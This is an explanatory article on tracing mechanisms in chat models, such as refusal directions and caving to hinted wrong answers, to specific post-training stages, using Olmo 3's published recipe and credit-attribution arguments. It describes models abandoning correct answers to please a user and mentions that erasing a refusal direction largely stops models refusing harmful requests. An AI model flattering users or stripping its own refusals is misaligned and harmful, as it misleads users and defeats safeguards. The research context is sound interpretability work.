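# Tracing a chat model's internal mechanisms to the stages of an undisclosed post-training recipe

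## What happens between a base model and a released chat model?

Developers build a chat model, a language model that answers users and follows their instructions, in two phases. In pretraining, they train a network on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) to predict the next token of a text. This produces a base model, which continues documents well but answers questions unreliably. In post-training, they train the same network further, on far less text, until it behaves like an assistant. Post-training usually has several stages, each with its own data, objective and starting weights. The recipe is the full set of stages with their order, data and settings, including any averaging of weights along the way.

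Many developers publish the final weights of a chat model, and sometimes those of its base model, but only partly describe the training stages in between. This matters to researchers who find a component in a chat model that controls some behaviour and want to know which part of the training is responsible for it.

### Weights, activations and mechanisms

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, about seven billion of them in a "7B" model. They stay fixed while people use the model. Activations are the numbers the network computes from those weights and a particular input, so they change with every prompt. Nearly all chat models are transformers, in which each token starts as a vector and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to that vector, which researchers call the residual stream. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the Allen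 Institute for AI's model family of the same name in unusual detail. In the 7B version, the vector has 4,096 entries and the stack has 32 layers.

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that the developer saves at a point in training. A lineage is a series of checkpoints, each trained from the one before.

A mechanism is an internal feature, direction or circuit that an experimenter has shown, by intervening on it, to affect the model's output. The definition requires an intervention because a pattern of activations can accompany a behaviour without influencing it.

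Refusal is the standard example. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examined 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights and found in each one a single direction in the residual stream that controls refusal. Erasing the direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones, and one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga. The direction was present both in models aligned by preference optimization (Llama 2, Llama 3, Gemma) and in models aligned by fine-tuning (Qwen, Yi), so finding it in a finished model is not by itself evidence of either kind of training.

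In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate refusal direction for each of 11 sets of prompts, ranging from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer. In Gemma 2 9B, one of their three models, the typical cosine similarity between two of these directions was 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. Adding any of the 11 had nearly the same effect, with refusals of harmful and harmless requests rising together. Removing directions did reveal differences between them. Without the safety direction, refusals of harmful requests collapsed, but the model still declined roughly 30 to 50 percent of the requests that called for a non-safety refusal, such as incomplete or unanswerable ones. The question of which stage produced "the refusal mechanism" is therefore ambiguous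 unless it specifies a direction and an effect.

### How the training methods differ

Every post-training method except merging has a training objective, and that objective depends on the probabilities that the model assigns to answers. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training*, write in this form:

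$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{1:t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $T$ for the length of the answer in tokens. Zhao and colleagues sort the methods by where the answers come from. In off-policy learning, the text comes from people, another model, or an earlier version of the same model. It can expose the model to behaviour that the model would not reliably produce on its own. In on-policy learning, the current model generates the text and receives feedback on it, so training covers the situations the model gets into. Zhao and colleagues use the labels to describe what dominates in a method, not as fixed categories.

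Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the objective of pretraining to selected material. The data are prompts with example answers, and training minimises

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{1:t-1})$$

A token the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to this loss, and a token it gave 0.1 adds about 2.3. The loss doesn't measure the quality of the answer, so training pushes the model toward the examples' errors and mannerisms as strongly as toward their facts. The person or machine that wrote the examples is therefore part of the explanation for the result.

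Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs two answers per prompt, a chosen one $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$. Both usually come from outside the model. The version in Olmo 3 maximises

$$\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\frac{p_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\frac{p_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

The reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from the start of the stage, $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how closely the objective ties the new model to the reference. The original form of DPO does not divide by answer length. At the first step, the model and its reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero. After that, the objective improves as the gap between the two answers widens, even if it widens mostly because the rejected answer becomes less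 likely.

The difference between DPO and SFT matters in practice. Ettinger and colleagues found that continuing SFT on the chosen answers alone lowered a 7B development model's average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5. Using DPO instead, with those answers paired with much worse ones, raised the score from 70.3 to 72.9.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) starts from prompts and an automatic check, such as a program that compares a mathematical result with the known solution or runs code against tests. It needs no example answers, because the model generates its own. A common algorithm for it is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and gives each an advantage, its reward $r$ minus the group's average:

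$$A_i = r(x, y_i) - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r(x, y_j)$$

Suppose two of eight answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average reward is 0.25, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The update then makes the tokens of the right answers more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable, with a limit that discourages large changes. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. In this plain form, the method can only reinforce answers that the model already sometimes produces. The standard version also divides each advantage by the spread of rewards within the group, but the Olmo 3 team dropped this step.

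Distillation trains a student model on the output of a teacher model. Its off-policy form has two variants. In one, the teacher generates answers and the student imitates them, which is SFT with a machine as the author. In the other, the student matches the teacher's full probabilities $p_T$ over every possible next token $v$, again on text from outside the student, by minimising

$$-\sum_t \sum_v p_T(v \mid x, y_{1:t-1}) \log p_\theta(v \mid x, y_{1:t-1})$$

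On-policy distillation (OPD) reverses the authorship: the student generates the answer and the teacher scores each token of it. A simple score is

$$s_t = \log p_T(y_t \mid x, y_{1:t-1}) - \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{1:t-1})$$

It is positive where the teacher assigns the student's token a higher probability than the student did, and training raises its expected total. Unlike the single reward of RLVR, it gives feedback at every token.

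Merging involves no text and no objective. The developer takes two or more checkpoints and averages their weights, for instance

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = w\,\theta_A + (1-w)\,\theta_B$$

with $w$ between 0 and 1. No training run ever passed through the resulting weights.

### Olmo 3, a recipe published in full

Ettinger and colleagues released Olmo 3 in two sizes, 7B and 32B, with data, code, training logs and intermediate checkpoints. Across the family, they used every method above except on-policy distillation.

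The Olmo 3 base model was trained in three phases. The 7B version went through 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion tokens of mid-training on selected data, and 50 billion tokens of training to handle long documents. For the 32B version, the team ran mid-training twice with the data in a different order and averaged the results. It also averaged the last three checkpoints of the long-document phase. The mid-training mix includes instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. Because the base model was already trained on text that resembles post-training data, a mechanism in the chat model may have formed before post-training.

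From this base the team trained three lineages. Olmo 3 Think generates a long reasoning trace before each answer, Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly, and the RL-Zero models skip SFT and DPO altogether. The 7B stages look like this:

| Checkpoint | Starts from | Training data | Who or what wrote the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think-SFT | Base | 2,268,468 examples | Mainly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 |
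| Think-DPO | Think-SFT | 150,000 pairs | Qwen3 32B (chosen), Qwen3 0.6B (rejected) |
| Think | Think-DPO | 104,869 prompts | The model in training |
| Instruct-SFT | Think-SFT | 2,152,112 examples | Existing datasets, GPT-4.1 and other GPT models |
| Instruct-DPO | Instruct-SFT | 259,922 pairs | Qwen3 32B and 0.6B, plus a pool of other models |
| Instruct | Instruct-DPO | 171,950 prompts | The model in training |
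| RL-Zero-Math | Base | 13,314 prompts | The model in training |

Think-SFT, the stage labelled "SFT" in the first row, is also off-policy distillation, because other companies' reasoning models generated nearly all the answers. About 750,000 of its examples are mathematics problems from one public collection, and many of these repeat a prompt with a different solution. Nearly 90,000 concern safety, and DeepSeek R1 generated both the reasoning and the reply for those. If a researcher traced a refusal direction to this stage, the model would have learned it largely from R1's refusals. The Allen Institute can publish the text that R1 generated but not R1's own training data.

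The SFT set for the 32B model is almost the same size (2,253,916 examples), but the checkpoint is a merge, meaning a weighted average, of two runs with different learning rates (the size of the training steps). DPO used 200,000 pairs for the 32B model and 150,000 for the 7B model.

The DPO stage of Think affects which prompts the reinforcement learning stage uses. For the 7B model, the team had the DPO checkpoint attempt each prompt eight times and removed the prompts it solved more than 62.5 percent of the time, so a different DPO stage would have left a different set of prompts. About a fifth of the prompts are general chat, where another language model, Qwen3 32B, grades the answer instead of a mechanical check. The first 32B Think model had 750 steps of this training. The team later continued the same run to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think.

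Instruct's SFT stage starts from Think-SFT rather than the base model, because Ettinger and colleagues found that this "warm-start" raised the average benchmark score of an intermediate 7B model by 3.3 points. The team then trained it on examples without reasoning traces, including about 228,000 on using external tools. Its preference data adds multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model. To keep chat replies short, the team capped the difference in length between chosen and rejected chat answers at 100 tokens. The released Instruct model has therefore gone through four post-training stages: Think-SFT, Instruct-SFT, Instruct-DPO and reinforcement learning.

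RL-Zero is the closest in the family to a single-stage recipe. The team applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, in separate runs for mathematics, code, precise instruction following and general chat, and in one run on a mix of them. They also removed prompts that overlapped with the pretraining and mid-training data, so that recall would be a less likely explanation for any gains. The family has seven RL-Zero models at 7B, counting two longer runs released as Olmo 3.1.

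Outside researchers already use these checkpoints as a set. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares 13 of them at 7B (the base model, three each from Think and Instruct, and six from RL-Zero) to locate the stage at which a model's answers become more alike. Its description of the recipe differs from the original in two places. It gives about 200,000 pairs for the 7B Think-DPO stage, which is the 32B figure, and about 105,000 prompts for each RL-Zero model, although the mathematics run had 13,314. Such slips are easy to make even with everything published, and they matter when an argument depends on how much data a stage contained.

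### What the final weights leave out

If the Allen Institute had released only the 7B base model and the finished Instruct model, a researcher could still compute a base-to-chat difference, meaning any comparison of those two models alone, whether in weights, activations or learned features. That difference would combine the effects of all four stages. The model's answers would offer little help in separating them. Ettinger and colleagues report that the Instruct-SFT checkpoints reply succinctly, with no remnants of the thinking traces on which Think-SFT had trained them. The release also wouldn't disclose that the team had applied reinforcement learning to two candidate DPO checkpoints and had chosen the final model by its scores, the length of its answers and an informal "vibe test". Some actual releases contain even less. The finished Qwen 3 32B, for example, came out without its base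 model.

A stage attribution is a claim that a particular stage produced, strengthened or removed a mechanism. Researchers can test such a claim for Olmo 3 on the checkpoints from before and after the stage, but for most chat models those checkpoints are not public. When can researchers credit a mechanism in a released chat model to one stage of its post-training? How much can they establish about its origin when the developer has published the final weights but only part of the recipe?

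## What does it mean to say that a stage produced a mechanism?

A researcher who claims that a mechanism "came from RL" may mean any of five things, and each calls for a different comparison.

| Claim | What to compare |
|---|---|
| The mechanism first appears after the stage | The checkpoints just before and just after the stage |
| It would be missing had the developer skipped the stage | The final model and a model trained with every other stage |
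| The stage alone suffices to produce it | The base model and a model trained with that stage only |
| The stage strengthened or exposed something already present | The mechanism's components, and their effect on behaviour, before and after the stage |
| The cause was the stage's data and not its algorithm | Models trained on the same data with different algorithms |

Some of these claims can be true of a mechanism while others are false. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied why models "cave," or abandon a correct multiple-choice answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one, for instance with "I think the answer is B." Much of this caving depends on a few attention heads, the transformer components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. In three of the five models tested, resetting eight heads to the values they had without the hint reversed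 69 to 92 percent of the changed answers.

A claim about when a behavior first appeared is reliable only to the extent that the earlier checkpoint can do the task used to test for it. When Gupta and colleagues compared base and finished models in chat format, post-training seemed to have added caving, or abandoning correct answers, in four of six cases. But most of the base models could barely answer questions in that format, so they had few correct answers to abandon. In plain text, which both kinds of model can read, the increase disappeared or reversed in three of those four cases.

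SFT is enough to produce caving in chat format. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on about 200 generic assistant examples, none containing a hint, and it caved at least as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples. Even 200 examples of code had about the same effect. The small runs also left the model worse at answering questions without hints, so the match is imperfect. Still, if almost any training in chat format is enough, the fact that SFT produces caving is weak evidence that the particular SFT data taught the model to follow hints.

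Reinforcement learning (RL) was the last stage in the two recipes they followed, Tulu 3 and OLMo 2, and it made hints more influential in 12 of 13 comparisons. To find out how, they swapped attention patterns in six middle layers between the checkpoints from before and after this stage. For "I think" hints, the swap moved each checkpoint 61 to 73 percent of the way to the other's level. In Tulu 3, the first control swaps failed a criterion they had set in advance, because some random sets of layers moved the effect about as much. Those sets included a layer with an important attention head, and new controls that excluded that layer had little effect. The claim that caving came from RL is therefore fairly well supported if it means that RL strengthened caving, but false if it means that caving first appeared during RL.

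### Strengthening and creating

A large gain in performance does not reveal whether a stage created a behaviour. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, consider training that maximises a reward $R$ while a penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps the model near the base model's probabilities $p_0$. The ideal result is

$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

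where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the base model gives a common answer a probability of 0.5 and a rare one 0.001, and only the rare one earns a reward of 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the rare answer's odds against the common one by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. An answer that was 500 times less likely becomes about 44 times more likely. On a benchmark this would look like a new ability, although the base model could already produce the answer.

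Li and Liu call such reweighting "elicitation". They use "creation" only for training that enables the model to produce something the base model could not practically produce with a finite budget of samples and computation. A language model gives almost every sequence of tokens some probability, so the distinction is meaningful only if the researcher states the budget.

Repeated sampling from the base model gives a rough test of whether training elicited an existing ability. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on puzzles about filtering and counting integers. Single-sample accuracy rose from 42.5 percent to between 70 and 77 percent, depending on the prompts. But with 64 attempts per problem, the base model already solved 98 of 100 test problems, and the trained models solved about 96. Under Li and Liu's definition, the training elicited this ability.

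Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, found the opposite in a controlled setting. After reinforcement learning (RL), their model solved problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Training first strengthened simple reduction steps and then combined them into compressed procedures that the model reused. The new strategies emerged only when pretraining had prepared the simple steps in a suitable form. Whether RL "created" the mechanism depends on whether "mechanism" means the steps or the procedure built from them.

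Interventions can directly test whether a stage reused existing parts. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) studies models that learn to rely on evidence in the prompt over what they memorised. The researchers found a direction in the starting model that increased this reliance, and after training they used the same direction to suppress the gains from SFT and from DPO. A direction that existed before training therefore controlled at least part of what each method had improved.

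### Data and algorithm

An RL stage differs from an SFT stage in its objective and in who writes the answers. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) separated these factors in a study of forgetting, the loss of old abilities during training on a new task. The researchers trained a 3B Qwen model on science questions with four methods. GRPO and a simpler RL method used the model's own answers, while SFT and a preference method called SimPO used answers from elsewhere. Only GRPO and SimPO learned from wrong answers as well as right ones. The model forgot less when trained on its own answers, whether or not the method used wrong ones, and the researchers attribute this to the source of the answers.

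*Retaining by Doing* (2025) tests that explanation more directly by running ordinary SFT on answers that a model had generated during GRPO. The resulting model gained slightly less than the GRPO model and forgot only slightly more.

The data explain most of the difference in forgetting in these experiments, but the cause of RL's advantage in accuracy on the new task remains open. Chaudhry compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which samples answers from the base model once, keeps the correct ones and applies SFT to them. With the same 73 training prompts, GRPO reached 77.8 percent on the test problems and rejection sampling reached 66.9 percent. Sampling afresh from the current model in three rounds closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap. The remaining 7.7 points can't be attributed to the algorithm alone, because GRPO refreshed its answers 300 times and also learned from its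 failures. The experiment covers only one synthetic task and one base model, with three runs per condition. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports that SFT can generalise as well as RL, given enough data from a suitable source.

### The effect of skipping a stage

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, give a formal definition for the claim about skipping. Let $\theta_K$ be the weights after all $K$ training steps. Let $\theta_K^{-S}$ be the weights that the same process would have reached if the steps in stage $S$ had left the model unchanged. For an input $x$ and a measure of behaviour $\gamma$, the effect of the stage is

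$$\tau_S = \gamma(x, \theta_K) - \gamma(x, \theta_K^{-S})$$

Zhang and colleagues set $\gamma$ to the logarithm of the probability of the correct output. A researcher studying a mechanism could instead set it to a measure of the mechanism's strength, such as how much refusals fall after erasing a direction. They would then have to decide whether to erase the final model's direction in both that model and the one that skipped the stage, or to search for a new direction in the latter.

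The definition also leaves open how to rerun the later stages. SFT on a stored dataset can run again unchanged, but in reinforcement learning a model that skipped an earlier stage would generate different answers to train on. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) treats stages as order-dependent transformations for this reason. In Olmo 3 the prompts also depend on an earlier stage, since the team used the DPO checkpoint to filter them. "Olmo 3 Think without DPO" could therefore mean a model trained on the old prompts or one trained on a new selection.

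The most direct way to measure a stage's effect is to retrain the model without that stage. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) did this for a critic, a model that predicts how well another model's answer will turn out. The critic's error was 0.051 with SFT followed by RL and 0.056 with RL alone, and the length of its reasoning fluctuated much more without SFT. The paper concludes that SFT is beneficial but not necessary.

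Retraining a large model for every stage is expensive, so Zhang and colleagues estimate the effect from a record of the original run. Their method assumes a standard optimizer, stochastic gradient descent with momentum. At step $k$, the optimizer computes the gradient $G_k$ of the loss on a batch of data, adds it to a running velocity $v$, and moves the weights:

$$v_{k+1} = \mu v_k + G_k + \lambda\theta_k, \qquad \theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta_k v_{k+1}$$

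Here $\eta_k$ is the learning rate, $\mu$ sets how much of the old velocity remains, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero. The estimate then takes four steps.

1. For one update $t$ in the stage, compute the change it made to the weights and the velocity:

$$w_{t+1} = \begin{pmatrix} \theta_{t+1} - \theta_t \\ v_{t+1} - v_t \end{pmatrix}$$

2. Carry this difference through every later update. A small change in the weights alters the next gradient by an amount that depends on the Hessian $H_k$, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on that step's batch. With $I$ for the identity matrix, this gives

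$$w_{k+1} = M_k w_k, \qquad M_k = \begin{pmatrix} I - \eta_k(H_k + \lambda I) & -\eta_k\mu I \\ H_k + \lambda I & \mu I \end{pmatrix}$$

3. At the end of training, take the part of $w_K$ that concerns the weights, $E_t$, and convert it into a change in behaviour: $\hat\tau_t = \nabla_\theta\gamma(x,\theta_K)^\top E_t$.

4. Add up $\hat\tau_t$ over all the updates in the stage.

In a model with one weight and no momentum or weight decay, $M_k$ is $1 - \eta_k H_k$. Suppose one update raised the weight by 0.10, and the next and final update had a learning rate of 0.1 and a second derivative of 2. For that final update $M_k$ is 0.8, so the difference shrinks to 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.08. If $\gamma$ rises by 3 per unit of weight, the estimated effect of the first update on $\gamma$ is 3 × 0.08 = 0.24.

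The calculation needs the weights, batch and learning rate at every step from the start of the stage to the end of training, as well as the velocities during the stage. A weight-only release contains $\theta_K$ and perhaps the base weights, but nothing about the path between them. Zhang and colleagues mention that one could approximate the path from major checkpoints. Language model developers also commonly use AdamW, a different optimizer that would require different matrices.

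Zhang and colleagues checked the estimates by retraining models with one stage removed. For small networks trained on handwritten digits, the correlation between estimated and actual effects averaged 0.95. It ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 for a Gemma 3 model trained in three stages to detect toxic comments, from 0.74 to 0.98 for a model that read chest X-rays, and from 0.55 to 0.84 for one that classified celebrities' hair colour. A high correlation shows that the method ranks test examples well by how much the stage affected them, but not that the estimated sizes are right. All the models were trained on supervised classification, and none of the training included DPO or reinforcement learning.

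They also derived an upper limit on the error. This limit grows with the square of the total size of the stage's updates and exponentially with the number of steps from the start of the stage to the end of training. The method should therefore work best for late stages with small updates. The hair-colour results fit this prediction, since the last stage was the easiest to estimate, but in the X-ray model the last stage was the hardest.

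### Four scores and several ways to divide them

Suppose a recipe consists of SFT followed by DPO, and a researcher scores the strength of some mechanism in four models. The base model scores 0.10, a model with SFT alone 0.20, a model with DPO alone 0.15, and the model with both 0.60. The whole recipe gained 0.50. The contribution of each stage depends on the question:

| Question | SFT | DPO | Sum |
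|---|---|---|---|
| How much did the score rise during the stage, in the order used? | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| How much lower would the final score be without the stage? | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| How much does the stage add to the base model by itself? | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| What does the stage add on average over both orders? | 0.275 | 0.225 | 0.50 |

Along the path, DPO adds 0.40 of the 0.50 gain. Yet skipping SFT reduces the gain by 0.45, more than the 0.40 lost by skipping DPO, because DPO adds only 0.05 without SFT before it. The gains from using each stage alone sum to 0.15. The other 0.35 appears only when the developer uses both stages, so skipping either one loses it, and the sum of the two reductions, 0.85, counts it twice.

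Zhang and colleagues' estimator could not reproduce these numbers. It adds up the effects of single updates, so its estimates for skipping SFT and for skipping DPO always sum to its estimate for skipping both. The true values are 0.45, 0.40 and 0.50. The first two sum to 0.85, not 0.50, so at least one of the three estimates would have to be wrong.

The last row of the table gives each stage's Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing a joint gain. It is the average of what the stage adds over every possible order of the stages. SFT adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.45 if it comes second, which averages to 0.275. DPO adds 0.05 if it comes first and 0.40 if it comes second, which averages to 0.225.

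*Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models* (2025) reports scores for all four combinations of SFT and GRPO. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct to turn word problems into solvable mathematical programs and tested it on 132 problems. The starting model solved 9.1 percent, SFT alone raised this to 34.1, GRPO alone to 23.5, and SFT followed by GRPO to 58.3. The researchers describe SFT as "by far the dominant driver" of the improvement. SFT did add more than GRPO when each was used alone, 25.0 points against 14.4, but when GRPO followed SFT, the two stages added almost the same number of solved problems, 33 for SFT and 32 for GRPO. Skipping SFT would lower the final score by 34.8 points and skipping GRPO would lower it by 24.2. The Shapley shares are 29.9 points for SFT and 19.3 for GRPO. The starting model was already a chat model, so these figures leave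 out whatever its own post-training contributed.

The researchers also tried DPO in place of GRPO. The drops from skipping each stage then added up to 27.4 points, less than the total gain of 31.1. But they had built the DPO pairs from answers generated by the SFT checkpoint. They used the same pairs to train the DPO-only model, so it learned from the SFT model's answers even though it skipped the SFT updates.

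### Whether one division is right

The reason to use the Shapley value is that it is the only rule that meets all four of these conditions. The shares sum to the whole gain. Two stages that always add the same amount get the same share. A stage that never changes the score gets nothing. If a researcher adds two scores together, each stage's share for the combined score is the sum of its shares for the two scores.

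None of these conditions is a fact about training. With two stages, the rule splits the joint 0.35 equally. Splitting it in proportion to what each stage achieves alone would give SFT 0.333 and DPO 0.167, and no further measurement of the four models could show which split is correct. The averaging also includes DPO before SFT, an order the developer never used, and assumes that it too would end at 0.60, though actual training in that order may end at a different value.

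DPO's share of the gain along the path also depends on the scale of the score. It falls from 80 to 61 percent on a logarithmic scale, like the one Zhang and colleagues use for probabilities.

Sometimes one of the scores has no useful meaning. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) began every recipe with SFT because it taught the model to answer with an option number, which the later stages and the evaluation required. A model without SFT could have scored badly just for answering in the wrong form. The study instead compared five paths, including DPO before GRPO and GRPO before DPO. The number of models needed also grows quickly with the number of stages. A full Shapley calculation for the four post-training stages of Olmo 3 Instruct would need 16 models, and the path its developers took supplies five.

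No single division of credit is right for every purpose. A developer deciding whether to drop DPO needs to compare what they would lose by skipping it, 0.40 in the invented example, with the cost of running it. If they want to replace the SFT data, they have to rerun DPO afterwards, because DPO's effect depends on the model it starts from.

To explain the mechanism, a scientist needs all four scores, preferably from repeated runs. Any division into two shares hides the most informative fact in the example, which is that DPO adds 0.05 without SFT and 0.40 after it. The scientist would then need to vary the data and the algorithm separately and intervene on the components, as in the experiments on forgetting and caving.

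An auditor usually wants to know whether a particular stage, or a particular supplier's data, made a difference to the released model. The drop in score from skipping a stage answers this for one stage at a time. These drops cannot be read as shares of the blame, since the two in the example add up to 170 percent of the gain. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating their scores as definitive evidence of individual fault, because a stage may reflect many earlier choices about data and labelling. An auditor who has only the base and chat models has only the scores 0.10 and 0.60, which are not enough to fill in any row of the table.

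## Why can a single base-to-chat difference not be divided among the stages?

An auditor who has only the base and chat models cannot determine how much each training stage contributed to the difference between them, however good the analysis of the billions of weights in each.

### The argument

Let $\theta_0$ be the base model's weights and $\theta_k$ the weights after stage $k$. The chat model's weights are then $\theta_K$, where $K$ is now the number of stages. The update of stage $k$ is the change it makes to the weights, $\Delta_k = \theta_k - \theta_{k-1}$. The argument has four premises.

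1. The total change is the sum of the updates:

$$\theta_K - \theta_0 = \Delta_1 + \Delta_2 + \dots + \Delta_K$$

The weight changes from each stage add up exactly to the base-to-chat difference for any kind of training, because each intermediate checkpoint appears in the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. A merge also counts as a stage, since it replaces one set of weights with another.

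2. The sum does not determine its parts. With $d$ weights, the total supplies $d$ numbers, while the updates contain $Kd$. A researcher could choose all but one of the updates at will and set the last one to make the sum come out right, so $(K-1)d$ numbers remain free. For the 7B version of Olmo 3 Instruct, which went through four post-training stages, that is about 21 billion.

3. The mechanisms in a chat model depend only on its final weights. If two recipes end in the same weights, the resulting models have the same activations and the same mechanisms, and they respond in the same way to every intervention.

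4. Stage attributions are claims about the updates and the checkpoints between them, and these can differ between two recipes that start and end at the same weights.

Any method that takes only the two models as input must therefore give the same answer for both recipes. If the correct attributions differ, the method is wrong about at least one of them. The attribution is not identifiable, meaning that the available observations do not determine it uniquely. This is true even if post-training began from the published base model, which a release may not guarantee.

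### An example with two weights

Imagine a model with only two weights. Raising one makes the model refuse more requests, and raising the other makes it flatter users more. The base model has both at 0, and the chat model has refusal at 3 and flattery at 1. The developer used SFT and then DPO. Here are two recipes that fit, with refusal listed before flattery:

| | SFT update | Weights after SFT | DPO update | Weights after DPO |
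|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe A | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (0, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Recipe B | (1, 3) | (1, 3) | (2, −2) | (3, 1) |

Recipes A and B produced the same finished model. In Recipe A, SFT produced all of the refusal and DPO produced all of the flattery. In Recipe B, DPO produced two thirds of the refusal, while SFT introduced the flattery and DPO removed most of it. To find the source of the flattery, an auditor should examine the preference pairs in Recipe A and the example answers in Recipe B. Without DPO, flattery would be 0 in Recipe A and 3 in Recipe B.

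Infinitely many other recipes fit as well. The SFT update can be any pair $(a, b)$, provided that the DPO update is $(3-a,\ 1-b)$.

A mechanism that one stage creates and a later stage removes does not appear in the base-to-chat difference. Suppose flattery measures 0 in both the base and chat models. The difference is 0 whether neither stage changed flattery or SFT raised it to 5 and DPO lowered it back to 0. Olmo 3 Instruct's behaviour changed in a similar way when it learned to write out long reasoning during Think-SFT and stopped during Instruct-SFT.

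In a real network, later training may suppress a mechanism without erasing it, so parts of it could survive in the weights. Finding those parts would still not reveal their history, because the same flattery of 1 is added in Recipe A and left over from earlier training in Recipe B.

### From weights to features

Researchers usually study activations instead of raw weights, but this does not avoid the problem, because activations depend only on the prompt and the weights, which the researcher already has for both models. Running more prompts reveals more about the base and chat models but nothing about the checkpoints between them.

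Activations can still make the total change easier to understand. A common tool for this is the crosscoder, which *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced at the AI company Anthropic. It extends the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Ideally, each direction stands for one concept that a person can recognise.

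A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models. For each input $x$, its encoder reads the activations of both models and computes a single number $f_j(x)$ for each feature $j$, which is zero when the feature is inactive. Its decoder then rebuilds each model's activations, using a separate direction $d_j$ for each model and a constant vector $b$:

$$\hat h^{\text{base}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

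Training minimises the squared errors of both reconstructions plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive:

$$L = \|h^{\text{base}} - \hat h^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|h^{\text{chat}} - \hat h^{\text{chat}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j(x)\left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

If a feature helps to rebuild only the chat model's activations, its base direction should shrink to almost nothing. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of the two directions:

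$$r_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|)}\right)$$

A feature whose chat and base directions have equal length scores 0.5. One with a chat direction of length 2 and a base direction of length 0.1 scores 0.975. A feature is "chat-only" if it scores at least 0.9.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups: shared, specific to the base model, and specific to the finished model. The two model-specific groups each contained between 4,000 and 5,000 features. The researchers expected these features to indicate what the model had "learned, or forgotten, during finetuning", but could not readily interpret most of them.

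### False "chat-only" features

A base direction of length zero is weak evidence that the base model lacks the concept. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) identified two ways the training penalty can shrink the base direction to zero for a concept that both models contain.

They call one of these complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has a strength of 4 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, and that $f_j$ and $\lambda$ are both 1. For a concept of strength $a$, a direction of length $b$ adds $(a-b)^2 + b$ to the loss, which is smallest at $b = a - 0.5$, or at $b = 0$ if $a$ is below 0.5. The chat direction therefore has length 3.5 and the base direction has length 0, so the concept looks absent from the base model even though it is there at a tenth of its strength in the chat model.

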